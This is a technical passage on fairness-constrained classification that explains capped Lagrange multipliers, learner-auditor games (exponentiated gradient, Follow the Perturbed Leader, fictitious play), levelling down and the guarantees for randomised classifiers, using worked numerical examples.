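Now the multipliers λ are chosen first, to maximise L, and the learner responds with the classifier D that minimises L. The resulting value is at most OPT, because seeing λ in advance can only help the learner. Kearns and colleagues use Sion's minimax theorem to show that the two values are equal. The theorem applies because L is linear in D and in λ, and because averaging two randomised classifiers, or two allowed vectors of multipliers, gives another of the same kind.

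Without randomisation, the two orders can give different answers. If the learner in the first example had to use just one of its two classifiers, only the constant one would meet the constraint, and the classifier-first value would be 0.30. The multiplier-first value would still be 0.225, reached at a multiplier of 7.5, and the two values are equal only once the learner can mix the classifiers.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, describe the same difficulty for neural networks and other non-convex models. There may be no single model and set of multipliers at which neither side could gain by changing its choice, so training can swing back and forth without settling. The same happens in the example. A multiplier just below 7.5 leads to the accurate classifier, whose violation pushes the multiplier up. A multiplier just above 7.5 leads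 to the constant classifier, whose unused tolerance pulls it down again.

### A cap on the prices

The gerrymandered classifier from the 800-person example shows why unbounded multipliers are a problem. With γ = 0.01, Black men have a Φ₋ of 0.0525. A multiplier of 10 on that constraint adds 0.525 to the objective, and a multiplier of 1,000 adds 52.5. Since the multiplier can grow without limit, the maximum is infinite. It is also infinite for a classifier with a violation of 0.010001, so it doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones.

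Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the sum of all the multipliers to a constant C:

Σ [λ₊(g) + λ₋(g)] ≤ C.

The minimum and maximum can still change places, because the average of two price lists that respect the cap also respects it.

With the cap in place, the best multipliers against a given classifier are easy to find. Let M be the largest of all the values Φ₊(D, g) and Φ₋(D, g). Every term in the Lagrangian's sum is a non-negative multiplier times a number no larger than M, so the sum is at most M times the total of the multipliers.

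- If M is above zero, the sum is at most C · M, and putting all of C on the most violated constraint reaches that value.
- If M is zero or below, the sum cannot exceed zero, and setting every multiplier to zero reaches that value.

Geometrically, with two constraints, the permitted multiplier pairs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (C, 0) and (0, C). A linear function on a triangle always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie with it. In the 800-person example, each of the four combinations of race and sex has an excess of 0.0525 in one direction or the other, so spreading C across all four gives the classifier the same penalty as putting it all on Black men.

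An algorithm therefore needs only the most violated constraint and the direction of the violation, not a full list of 10⁴⁶ multipliers. The auditor's search already finds both through cost-sensitive classification.

A fast method for maximising the Lagrangian over multipliers with total at most C would also give a fast audit. Subtracting err(D) from the maximum, dividing by C and adding γ gives the largest violation in G whenever that violation exceeds the tolerance γ. Maximising over the multipliers is therefore as hard as auditing, and the same worst-case results apply.

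If the search returns the wrong subgroup, the multipliers are wrong too, and C scales the resulting error in the penalty. In an earlier example, linear regression returned "all men", with a violation of 0.05, although Black men had a violation of 0.0625. With C = 10 and γ = 0.01, the learner would face a penalty of 0.4 instead of the maximum of 0.525.

### What the learner pays

Putting the best multipliers back into the Lagrangian removes them from the formula:

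max over λ of L(D, λ) = err(D) + C · max(0, V(D) − γ),

where V(D) is the largest size-weighted violation of any subgroup in G. The learner pays its error rate plus C times the amount by which its worst violation exceeds the tolerance.

Here is the calculation for the 800-person example, with combinations of race and sex as the subgroups, γ = 0.01 and C = 10:

| | Gerrymandered classifier | Constant classifier |
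|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest violation | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Excess over γ | 0.0525 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.525 | 0 |
| Total cost | 1.025 | 0.5 |

The gerrymandered classifier has a higher total of error plus penalty than a classifier that gets every label wrong. A classifier that is always wrong would have an FPR of 100% in every subgroup, so its penalty would be 0 and its total would be 1. The constant classifier makes as many errors as the gerrymandered one but has no penalty. Race and sex do not help predict the true label in this population, so a learner that can use only those two attributes loses no accuracy by treating everyone alike.

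The penalty depends only on the largest violation. If that violation is 0.02, the penalty is the same whether one subgroup reaches it or a hundred do. To lower the penalty, the learner has to reduce the violation in every subgroup tied for the largest.

With the multipliers gone, the result looks like ordinary training with a penalty of weight C. Cotter and colleagues argue for starting from constraints because fixed penalties require practitioners to find a weight for each goal, and these weights can interact in unexpected ways. By contrast, a requirement that a rate reach 80% means the same thing regardless of how many other constraints there are.

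The penalty in the formula keeps this advantage as long as C is large enough. The next table shows the two classifiers from the start of the section, with the learner using the accurate one at different rates.

| Use of the accurate classifier | Error rate | Violation | Total cost, C = 5 | Total cost, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 22.5% | 0.010 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
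| 75% | 18.75% | 0.015 | 0.2125 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 15% | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

With C = 10, the half-and-half mixture minimises the penalised objective and meets the tolerance exactly. Any other cap above 7.5 gives the same result, so the cap does not need tuning. With C = 5, always using the accurate classifier minimises the objective despite the penalty, and the violation is twice the tolerance.

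### What an optimal multiplier measures

The threshold of 7.5 is the rate at which the lowest achievable error rate falls as the tolerance γ rises. For γ up to 0.02, the learner can use the accurate classifier for a share γ/0.02 of decisions, which gives an error rate of 0.30 − 7.5γ. Raising γ from 0.010 to 0.011 therefore lowers the error rate from 22.5% to 21.75%. Above 0.02, the constraint no longer restricts the learner, so raising γ further does not reduce the error rate and the optimal multiplier is zero.

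Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, give the general rule that an optimal multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as its constraint is loosened and the others stay fixed. The rule requires that the minimum and maximum can be swapped and that the rate exists. In the example, the rate does not exist at γ = 0.02 because the error abruptly stops falling there, and every multiplier from 0 to 7.5 is optimal. For non-convex models, Barthakur and Chamon prove only an approximate version of the rule.

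Raising γ loosens the constraints for all subgroups in both directions, so the minimum error falls at a rate equal to the sum of all the optimal multipliers. A constraint that the best classifier meets with slack has a multiplier of zero. The subgroups with nonzero multipliers are those whose constraints reduce accuracy, and they need not be the ones with the worst false-positive rates before training.

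Barthakur and Chamon found that multipliers can carry information that training errors do not. They trained an image classifier to fit its training data perfectly, with a separate constraint for each of 100 image classes. The final multipliers had a 0.89 correlation with the classes' error rates on new images.

Optimal multipliers usually differ from the best reply to any one classifier, which either puts the full weight C on one constraint or sets every multiplier to zero. In the two-classifier example with C = 10, the best replies are 0 and 10, and the optimal multiplier is 7.5, their average with a weight of three quarters on 10. With many subgroups, the optimal multipliers average over corners that correspond to different subgroups.

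Published results allow a rough estimate, on real data, of how much the error rate rises per unit of violation removed. Kearns and colleagues, predicting which US communities have high rates of violent crime, cut the largest violation they could find from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%, an average ratio of about 1.9. In their first experiment on the same data, the error rate was about 21% when the violation reached zero, so removing the last 0.005 added roughly another five percentage points of error, a ratio of 10 or more.

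The theory also predicts that each equal reduction in the tolerance γ raises the lowest achievable error rate by at least as much as the one before. This is because mixing the best classifiers for two tolerances in equal proportions gives a classifier that meets the tolerance halfway between them, with the average of their error rates. The best classifier for the halfway tolerance is at least as accurate as this mixture.

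### What the cap costs

An algorithm normally stops at an approximate solution. This is a pair (D, λ) at which the learner could lower its cost by at most ν by changing D, and the auditor could raise it by at most ν by changing λ. Kearns and colleagues prove that the error rate of D is then at most OPT + 2ν, and that no subgroup's violation exceeds

γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

The proof compares D with D\*, the most accurate classifier that meets every constraint. Let the excess be the amount by which D's largest violation exceeds γ, or zero if that violation is at most γ.

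1. The best capped multipliers against D would make its cost err(D) + C · excess. The multipliers λ come within ν of this, so err(D) + C · excess ≤ L(D, λ) + ν.
2. D comes within ν of the cheapest reply to λ, so L(D, λ) ≤ L(D\*, λ) + ν.
3. D\* breaks no constraint, so the prices cannot add to its cost, and L(D\*, λ) ≤ OPT.
4. Combining these gives err(D) + C · excess ≤ OPT + 2ν.

The error bound follows because the excess is never negative. The violation bound follows because OPT and err(D) both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1.

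The guarantee is weak for small caps. With C = 10 and an exact solution, it allows violations up to 0.1 above the tolerance, although no violation can exceed 0.125 in a population where half the people are negatives. A cap of 1,000 would reduce this allowance to 0.001, but high caps slow training. In the algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues use, the limit on the number of rounds grows with the square of the cap.

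Kearns and colleagues set C = 1/ν in their theory and C = 10 in their experiments, where they call it "more of a nuisance parameter" than a control. Larger values did not change their findings qualitatively. Step 4 helps explain why a small cap can work. The excess is at most (OPT − err(D) + 2ν)/C, so it depends on how much accuracy the learner could gain by breaking the constraint. In the crime data, the gain at a tolerance of 0.005 was about four percentage points, if 12% is close to the lowest error rate that any linear classifier can reach. With C = 10, an exact solution could then exceed the tolerance by at most 0.004, which is far less than 0.1 but still large compared with the tolerance itself.

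Cotter and colleagues prove a sharper kind of bound for caps that exceed the sum of the optimal multipliers. If Λ is that sum, the excess in the present problem is at most 2ν/(C − Λ), and an exact solution does not exceed the tolerance at all. Kearns and colleagues note that Λ is not generally known. But it cannot be very large if some classifier meets every constraint with a margin, and the constant classifier does, since each of its Φ values is −γ. At the optimal prices it therefore costs err(constant) − γΛ. No classifier costs less than OPT at those prices, so

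Λ ≤ (err(constant) − OPT)/γ.

In the two-classifier example this gives (0.30 − 0.225)/0.01 = 7.5, which is exact. The better of the two constant classifiers is never wrong more than half the time, so Λ is at most 1/(2γ). With γ = 0.01, any cap above 50 is high enough for any data and subgroup class. The limit rises as the tolerance shrinks, and the argument gives no limit when the tolerance is zero, because there is no margin.

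### When the constraints fit in a list

Agarwal and colleagues reach the same best reply for a few fixed groups. Their function sets the multipliers to zero if the classifier meets every constraint, and otherwise puts the whole cap, B, on the most violated one. To find that constraint, a program compares each group's rate with its limit, so two groups require four comparisons and no search.

Recent papers still use this list form. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) also derives two non-negative multipliers for each group, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) applies a similar Lagrangian to classifiers with more than two labels.

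Since Agarwal and colleagues do not weight gaps by group size, their cap treats small groups differently. In the size-weighted version, a constraint with multiplier λ contributes

λ · (α · gap − γ) = λα · (gap − γ/α),

so the learner never pays more than Cα per unit of gap. With C = 10, each percentage point beyond the limit costs up to 0.025 for a subgroup with α = 0.25, but at most 0.002 for one with α = 0.02. A low cap therefore weakens the protection of small subgroups further, on top of their looser limits. Without size-weighting, the highest price per unit of gap is B for every group. The difference disappears in an exact solution if the cap exceeds the sum of the optimal multipliers, because the classifier then meets every constraint.

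A short list of subgroups also allows a cruder method, grid search. For statistical parity between two groups, the multipliers reduce to a single number, so Agarwal and colleagues can try a range of values, train an ordinary classifier for each and keep the one with the best balance of error and disparity. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalised odds, which they consider too computationally demanding. When the subgroups are defined by linear rules on 18 attributes, a grid is infeasible, and the multipliers have to come from the auditor's search.

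## Repeated play between learner and auditor

A program can approximate the best multipliers by having a learner and an auditor play a game over many rounds. In each round, the learner picks a classifier and the auditor picks multipliers. The Lagrangian is the learner's loss and the auditor's gain, so the game is zero-sum. As before, the auditor's best reply puts either the full weight C on one constraint or no weight on any.

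### What each label costs the learner

For given multipliers, the learner's best reply is the solution to a cost-sensitive classification problem, like the auditor's search. Let s(g) be subgroup g's share of all negatives. A false positive inside g adds 1/n to α(g) · FPR(D, g), and a false positive anywhere adds s(g)/n to α(g) · FPR(D). Kearns and colleagues therefore give label 0 a cost of zero for everyone and label 1 these costs:

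- For a positive, −1/n, because the label avoids an error.
- For a negative, (1/n) · [1 + Σ (λ₊(g) − λ₋(g)) · (s(g) − g(xᵢ))], summing over the subgroups g in G.

The 1 in the brackets is the error itself, and the sum is the effect of that error on the penalties.

Suppose the auditor in the 800-person example puts a weight of 10 on the excess of false positives among Black men. They are a quarter of the negatives, so s = 0.25. The costs of a positive label are then:

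| Person | Calculation | Cost of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black man, true label 0 | 1 − 10 × (0.25 − 1) | 8.5/800 |
| Anyone else, true label 0 | 1 − 10 × 0.25 | −1.5/800 |
| Anyone, true label 1 | −1 | −1/800 |

The learner's penalty for wrongly flagging a Black man is 8.5 times the penalty for an ordinary error. It receives a reward of 1.5/800 for wrongly flagging anyone else, which is more than it receives for correctly flagging someone. These false positives are rewarded because they raise the overall FPR, which narrows the gap between that rate and the rate for Black men.

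The learner can use only race and sex, so it adds up the losses in each cell. Flagging all the Black men would increase its total loss by 100 × 8.5 − 100 × 1 = 750 (in units of 1/800), while flagging any other cell would reduce it by 250. Its best reply is to label Black men negative and everyone else positive. This raises the number of innocent people flagged from 200 to 300. A learner that knew every true label would still flag the same 300 people.

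The learner is rewarded for false positives outside the subgroup only when λ · s is above 1, which here means a multiplier above 4. The auditor's average multiplier over many rounds may be lower, but any positive multiplier on a subgroup's excess lowers the penalty for false positives outside that subgroup below what it would be without the constraint.

### Levelling down

In philosophy, the levelling-down objection to this kind of equality is that making the better-off worse off, without benefiting anyone else, is not an improvement even though it reduces inequality. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply this objection to fairness constraints. Their main example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Once its designers have improved detection for Black patients as far as they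 can, they could still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients, but this would not help any Black patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also tested the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a toolkit that includes the algorithm, on US census data, and let the decision trees grow deeper so that the trees could treat men and women differently. One run required equal true-negative rates, which is false-positive parity because a true-negative rate is one minus the FPR. In that run, the true-negative rate rose for men and fell for women.

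That result is not pure levelling down, because one group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the figures alone whether the women's loss was necessary for the men's gain. In this dataset, a false positive is a low earner classified as a high earner, which could help or harm that person depending on how the classification is used.

The proposed explanation applies beyond the experiment. Parity fixes the difference between two groups' false-positive rates but not their level, so the learner chooses the level that loses the least accuracy. Classifiers are unsure about some people in every group, and changing those people's labels loses little accuracy. Moving both groups' rates towards each other is therefore usually the most accurate way to close a gap. Bringing the worse-off group to the better-off group's rate would mean changing labels about which the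 classifier is more confident.

Levelling down is sometimes defensible. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the dispute was resolved, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a developer might similarly make a model worse for an advantaged group to force its owner to improve it for everyone. They doubt that people who apply fairness constraints often have such a reason, since most never check which group the constraints made worse off.

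The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts its delivery of some advertisements to bring the audience's make-up closer to a target. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the adjustment reduced the measured disparities but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's metrics track differences in exposure rather than false positives, but, as with a size-weighted violation, a smaller disparity doesn't show whether one group did better or the other did worse. An auditor of a retrained classifier should therefore publish each group's FPR before and after retraining.

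### Lowering the worst rate instead

Minimax fairness aims to make the highest group error rate as low as possible, rather than to make the rates equal. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that this never gives any group a higher error rate than exact equality would. If a classifier gives every group an error rate of 38%, the highest group rate under the minimax classifier is at most 38%, so no group is worse off.

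Equalising error rates across groups, rather than minimising the highest one, can substantially raise the error rate of every group. On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex, Diana and colleagues' minimax method gave a highest group error rate of about 32.5%, and some groups had rates as low as 29.5%. An algorithm for equal error rates, using the same type of classifier, gave every group a rate between 38% and 39%. These rates cover errors of all kinds and were measured on the training data.

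The pure minimax problem has a useless solution for false positives, because a classifier that never flags anyone has an FPR of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues instead minimise overall error while keeping every group's FPR below a cap. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose an equivalent constraint, a minimum true-negative rate for every group. Without a cap, minimising overall error on the COMPAS data gave a worst-group FPR of about 37%. A cap of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and a cap of zero gave 44%.

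Under a cap, each multiplier adds to the learner's penalty for a false positive inside its group and has no effect on anyone outside it, so the learner is never rewarded for a false positive. The cap also keeps the weight on each person's error positive, which lets the learner use standard methods such as logistic regression. Equality constraints can produce negative weights, which those methods cannot handle.

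Diana and colleagues work from a list of groups, and their limit on the number of rounds for the capped problem grows with the square of the list's length. The subgroup search described earlier would also work with a cap, since

α(g) · [FPR(D, g) − cap] = (1/n) Σ [pᵢ − cap], summing over the negatives in the subgroup.

The auditor only has to subtract a fixed cap in place of the overall FPR.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found that reaching a given level of equality with caps typically loses more accuracy than using an equality constraint, because the learner can no longer equalise outcomes by harming the better-off group. A cap of 5% also permits a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of one group and nobody in another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. For false positives, this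 could mean requiring parity and forbidding any group's FPR from exceeding its level in the unconstrained classifier. Both requirements are linear, so the same kind of game can enforce them, and a classifier that flags nobody always satisfies both.

### Why the players need a memory

In the 800-person example, the learner has just labelled everyone except Black men positive. If each side now keeps answering the other's latest move, the game never settles:

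1. The overall FPR is 75% and Black men's is zero, so they have a shortfall of 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.094. The auditor moves its weight of 10 to that shortfall.
2. Wrongly flagging a Black man now earns 6.5/800, and wrongly flagging anyone else costs 3.5/800. The learner labels Black men positive and everyone else negative.
3. The overall FPR is 25% and Black men's is 100%, so they have an excess of 0.094. The auditor moves its weight back to the excess, and the learner returns to the classifier it started with.

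Both classifiers have a larger violation than the original classifier's 0.0625. But a randomised classifier that uses each of them half the time gives all four cells an FPR of 50%, so its violation is zero. The solution is therefore the average of the moves.

A player's regret is how much better it would have done, per round, by playing the best fixed move against everything the opponent played. Freund and Schapire proved in 1996 that if both players have low regret, their average moves are close to an equilibrium. To prove this, let v be the learner's average loss per round, D̄ the mixture of all its classifiers, λ̄ the average of the auditor's multipliers, and r_L and r_A the learner's and auditor's regrets.

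1. No fixed multipliers would have raised the average cost by more than r_A. Because L is linear, the average cost of the learner's classifiers against fixed multipliers λ is L(D̄, λ). So L(D̄, λ) is at most v + r_A for every λ.
2. No fixed classifier would have lowered the average cost by more than r_L, so L(D, λ̄) is at least v − r_L for every D.
3. L(D̄, λ̄) itself satisfies both limits, so neither player could gain more than r_L + r_A by moving away from the averages.

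A player who moves second in each round and always gives the best reply has no regret, so it is enough for one side to do this while the other learns slowly. Agarwal and colleagues have the auditor learn slowly and the learner give best replies, while Kearns and colleagues reverse these roles.

### Exponentiated gradient on a list of constraints

Agarwal and colleagues' procedure keeps a running score θ for every constraint, starting at zero. Each round has these steps:

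1. The auditor turns the scores into multipliers, λₖ = B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where B is the multiplier bound. The sum in the denominator runs over all the constraints.
2. The learner finds the best classifier for those multipliers with one call to its cost-sensitive solver.
3. The program averages all the classifiers and all the multipliers so far, and computes how much either side could gain by leaving its average. If the answer is at most ν, it stops.
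4. Otherwise it adds η times each constraint's violation to that constraint's score, where η is a step size.

The exponential makes a multiplier grow quickly when its constraint keeps failing, and the 1 in the denominator lets all the multipliers shrink when no constraint keeps failing.

In the earlier example, the accurate classifier has an error of 15% and a violation of 0.02, the constant one has an error of 30% and a violation of zero, the tolerance is 0.01 and the bound is 10. For ν = 0.01, the theory gives η = 5. The multiplier starts at 5, so the learner picks the accurate classifier, and each round with it adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the score. After 22 rounds the multiplier passes 7.5 and the learner switches to the constant classifier, which lowers the score by 0.05. The two classifiers then alternate. The program stops after 63 rounds, 42 of them with the accurate classifier. The mixture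 has an error of 20% and a violation of 0.013, slightly over the tolerance because the solution is approximate.

The guaranteed maximum number of rounds is

4ρ²B² · log(number of constraints + 1) / ν²,

where ρ is the most by which any classifier can miss a constraint's limit, in either direction. In the example that comes to 277 rounds, over four times as many as the program needed.

This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so adding constraints raises it slowly. With B = 10, ν = 0.1 and ρ = 2, which is high enough for any false-positive gap, the limit is about 260,000 rounds for men and women, 1.9 million for the 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes-or-no attributes, and 17 million for 10⁴⁶ subgroups. Each round, however, requires a score for every constraint in step 1 and every constraint's violation in step 4, so even one round with 10⁴⁶ subgroups could not finish in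 practice. A search that returns only the worst subgroup doesn't avoid this work, because exponentiated gradient must also update all the others.

### Follow the Perturbed Leader

Kearns and colleagues avoid listing the subgroups by swapping the roles. The auditor now gives the best reply, which only requires finding the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner must have low regret. There are also too many classifiers to list, but each one's total loss is the sum of a separate loss for each person it labels positive. The learner therefore only has to track n numbers, one for each person in the data.

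The learner uses a method called Follow the Perturbed Leader:

1. Add up the costs that the auditor's past multipliers imply for each person.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each person, scale it, and add it to the cost of labelling that person positive.
3. Use the solver to find the classifier with the lowest total cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with new random numbers. The resulting collection of classifiers is the learner's move for the round.
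5. The auditor gives its best reply to this collection.

At the end, the program builds the final mixture by picking past rounds at random and drawing fresh noise for each. The noise prevents the jumps seen in the 800-person example by ensuring that a small change in the accumulated costs changes the probabilities only slightly. Without it, a tiny change could switch the learner from one classifier to its opposite.

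The learner's regret after T rounds is at most 2n^(1/4)(1 + C)/√T, which doesn't depend on the number of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues set C = 1/ν and arrive at

T = 4√n · ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

rounds, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The fourth power comes from two sources. Halving ν requires half the regret, which takes four times as many rounds, and it also doubles C, which takes four times as many again.

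Here are the results for 2,000 records, about as many as in the crime data, with δ = 0.05. The last two columns use the earlier bounds for approximate solutions.

| ν | Rounds | Error above the best possible | Violation above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 million | up to 20 points | up to 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 106 million | up to 10 points | up to 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 66 billion | up to 2 points | up to 0.010 |

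The guarantee in the first row is too weak to be useful. In the crime data, a constant classifier that labels every community low-crime has an error rate of 30% and a violation of zero. Even without a fairness constraint, the error rate there was about 12%. If the best fair classifier does no better than that, the constant classifier meets the guarantee without any training.

The number of rounds also understates the computation required, because step 4 calls the solver many times per round. The formula for the number of calls contains a constant that Kearns and colleagues leave unspecified. If it is 1, the settings in the first row, with linear rules on 18 attributes, need more than 5 million calls per round and over 30 trillion in total. The theorem is useful for showing that the computation grows polynomially when the solvers are perfect, even though there are far too many subgroups to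 list, but not for deciding how long to run a program.

### Fictitious play

For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues chose a much older and simpler procedure, fictitious play, which dates from 1949. Each side acts as though the other were choosing at random from its own past moves:

1. The learner averages all the auditor's past multipliers and finds the best single classifier against that average.
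2. The auditor takes the mixture of all the learner's past classifiers and finds the best multipliers against it.
3. The program adds both replies to the record and starts the next round.

Each round requires one solver call to compute the learner's reply and one search to compute the auditor's, and uses no random numbers. The learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader without the perturbation.

The two-classifier example shows how the play settles. Start with the accurate classifier and a multiplier of zero, set C = 10, and break ties in favour of the accurate classifier and the zero multiplier. The auditor answers 10 in each of the first rounds, so the average multiplier climbs from 0 to 5, 6.7, 7.5 and then 8. At that point the learner switches to the constant classifier. The auditor keeps answering 10 until the constant classifier makes up half the record. By then the average multiplier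 has overshot to 9, and the learner goes on choosing the constant classifier until the average is back at 7.5. The mixture swings around the right answer, which is 50% and a violation of 0.010:

| Classifiers in the record | Share that are the accurate one | Violation of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.020 |
| 12 | 42% | 0.008 |
| 25 | 72% | 0.014 |
| 40 | 45% | 0.009 |
| 61 | 64% | 0.013 |
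| 84 | 46% | 0.009 |
| 113 | 60% | 0.012 |

Halving the swing takes roughly four times as many rounds. That is tolerable with two classifiers and one constraint, but a larger game is not guaranteed to converge at a similar pace. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in the limit, but her theorem does not bound the number of rounds. In 2018, Kearns and colleagues mentioned a conjecture that it converges quickly in fairly general circumstances.

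A program can partly make up for the missing guarantee by measuring the gap as it runs, as Agarwal and colleagues do in step 3 of their procedure. It computes the best reply to each side's average, and if neither side could gain more than ν, the current mixture is a ν-approximate solution, regardless of how it was produced. A limit known in advance is then useful only for planning. But the test needs the true best replies. If the solver misses a better reply, the measured gap will be too small.

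### Solvers that make mistakes

All the guarantees so far assume perfect solvers for both players. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, relax this assumption for the learner. Their method extends exponentiated gradient to classifiers with more than two labels, and it can enforce several fairness definitions at once. Suppose the learner's solver always returns a classifier whose cost is within τ of the lowest. After T rounds, the combined amount that the two sides could gain by changing their moves is at most a constant times

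B · √log(number of constraints + 1) / √T,

plus τ. More rounds shrink the first part but not the second.

The solver's mistakes do not build up from round to round. Under the bounds for approximate solutions, a τ of 0.05 with a multiplier bound of 10 adds at most 10 percentage points to the permitted error and 0.01 to the permitted violation. However, the theorem requires a τ that holds in every round, and someone who uses linear regression as the solver cannot know its value. Boubekraoui and colleagues also work with a list of constraints, so their auditor can check each one and never misses a violation.

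With a huge subgroup class, the auditor's mistakes are the greater worry. The regret theorem allows for small ones. If the search always finds a violation within ε of the largest, the auditor loses at most C · ε per round. When regression returned "all men" instead of Black men, ε was 0.0125. With C = 10, a miss of that size in every round would add at most 25 percentage points to the permitted error and 0.025 to the permitted violation. On the gerrymandered 800-person classifier, regression finds nothing, so the measured gap would be zero from the first round.

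### Adjusting a calibrated score

*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) replaces repeated training with a single risk score. The score is trained to be multicalibrated, meaning roughly that it is calibrated within every subgroup as well as overall. Only the threshold for a positive label is then changed to meet the size-weighted false-positive constraint. Let S be the sum of λ(g) · (g(x) − s(g)) over the subgroups, where λ(g) is positive if the multiplier is on an excess and negative if it is on a shortfall. As long as 2 + S is positive, the best classifier flags a person whose score is above (1 + S)/(2 + S). With no multipliers, the threshold is 50%. A multiplier of 2 on Black men's excess in the 800-person example would raise it to 71% for Black men and lower it to 33% for everyone else, so this method can level down too. The game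 still runs over many rounds, but a formula now gives the learner's reply, so no round needs a solver, and the same score can be reused for other tolerances. On census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by sex and race, 2,000 rounds brought the worst violation to 0.0098 for a tolerance of 0.01, with an error of about 20%. The score in that test came from ordinary boosted trees, with no guarantee of multicalibration, and the theory allows up to 45 points of extra classification error for a calibration error of 0.01. The method also requires a list of the groups, because each has its own multiplier. The thresholds depend on a person's protected attributes when the decision is made, which is illegal in some settings, such as consumer lending in the United States.

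## What the guarantee for a randomised classifier covers

The game between learner and auditor produces a mixture of classifiers. The bounds on error and constraint violation apply to the mixture as a whole, not to each classifier in it. An organisation that draws one classifier and uses it for everyone may therefore violate a constraint that the mixture satisfies.

### Why the theory needs mixtures

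A mixture's error rate and signed violations are weighted averages of those of its classifiers, so the learner's problem is a linear programme. Such a programme always has an optimal solution that uses at most one more classifier than there are constraints that hold with equality. In the earlier example with a single constraint, two classifiers were enough.

If the learner had to choose one classifier, every weight would have to be 0 or 1, and linear programming theory would no longer apply. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) write that every algorithm they know of with a theoretical guarantee for this kind of constrained training returns a mixture.

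Mixing can also improve accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* shows that when a classifier may use group membership, the best randomised classifier with equal false-positive rates is in general more accurate than the best deterministic one. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021), which studies performance measures without group constraints, links the advantage of randomising to large numbers of people with exactly the same predicted risk. A deterministic rule that uses only race and sex must flag all Black men or none, while a mixture can give them any FPR between 0 and 1. With more detailed records, a deterministic rule can separate people more finely, so randomising helps less.

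### The average and the single draw

A randomised classifier could apply, with equal probability, either the gerrymandered classifier from the 800-person example, which flags Black men and white women, or its opposite, which flags Black women and white men.

| | Gerrymandered | Opposite | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, Black men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| FPR, Black women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| FPR, white men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
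| FPR, white women | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Largest violation in any cell | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The mixture has no violation in any subgroup based on race and sex, but each classifier in it violates parity as badly as the original classifier. Training can produce mixtures like this, as it did when the learner and auditor each kept responding to the other's most recent choice.

How close the actual decisions come to parity depends on how often the organisation draws a classifier from the mixture. The table gives the violation for Black men over a year if the organisation applies the mixture to 80,000 people in the same proportions. For repeated draws, the figure is the standard deviation of the violation around zero.

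| When the organisation draws a classifier | Violation for Black men |
|---|---|
| Once, for everyone | 0.0625 |
| Every week | about 0.009 |
| Separately for each person | about 0.0005 |

With a separate draw for each person, chance differences largely cancel out, and they shrink as the population grows. With one draw for everyone, the violation is 0.0625 however large the population is. Weekly draws bring the year's total close to parity, but each week's decisions still have a violation of 0.0625.

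Research on dividing goods fairly makes the same distinction. In *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), ex-ante fairness concerns expected outcomes, while ex-post fairness must hold for every possible outcome. Giving each item to a randomly chosen person is fair ex ante, even though one person may end up with everything. The paper also proves that randomisation does not improve ex-post guarantees in its model. Similarly, if every classifier in a mixture had to satisfy the false-positive parity constraint, the most accurate one would be at least as accurate as the mixture, so the learner would have no reason to mix.

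### How an auditor measures a mixture

An auditor with access to the mixture can search the subgroups using each person's exact chance of receiving a positive label. This is easy with fictitious play because its mixture is a list of classifiers, one per round.

Follow the Perturbed Leader produces mixtures with too many members to list. The program instead samples m classifiers and uses the share that label a person positive as an estimate of that person's chance. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this changes the Lagrangian by at most ξ for every permitted set of multipliers at once, provided that

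m ≥ c₀ · C² · (ln(1/δ) + d₂ · ln n) / ξ².

Here C is the multiplier bound, d₂ is the VC dimension of the subgroup class, n is the number of people in the data and c₀ is a constant that the proof does not specify. The required sample grows with d₂ · ln n, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of subgroups, and does not depend on how many classifiers the learner can choose from. C matters because it scales up any error in a violation. An error of ξ in the Lagrangian means an error of at most 2ξ/C in a violation, so C cancels out if an auditor only wants to measure violations to a fixed precision.

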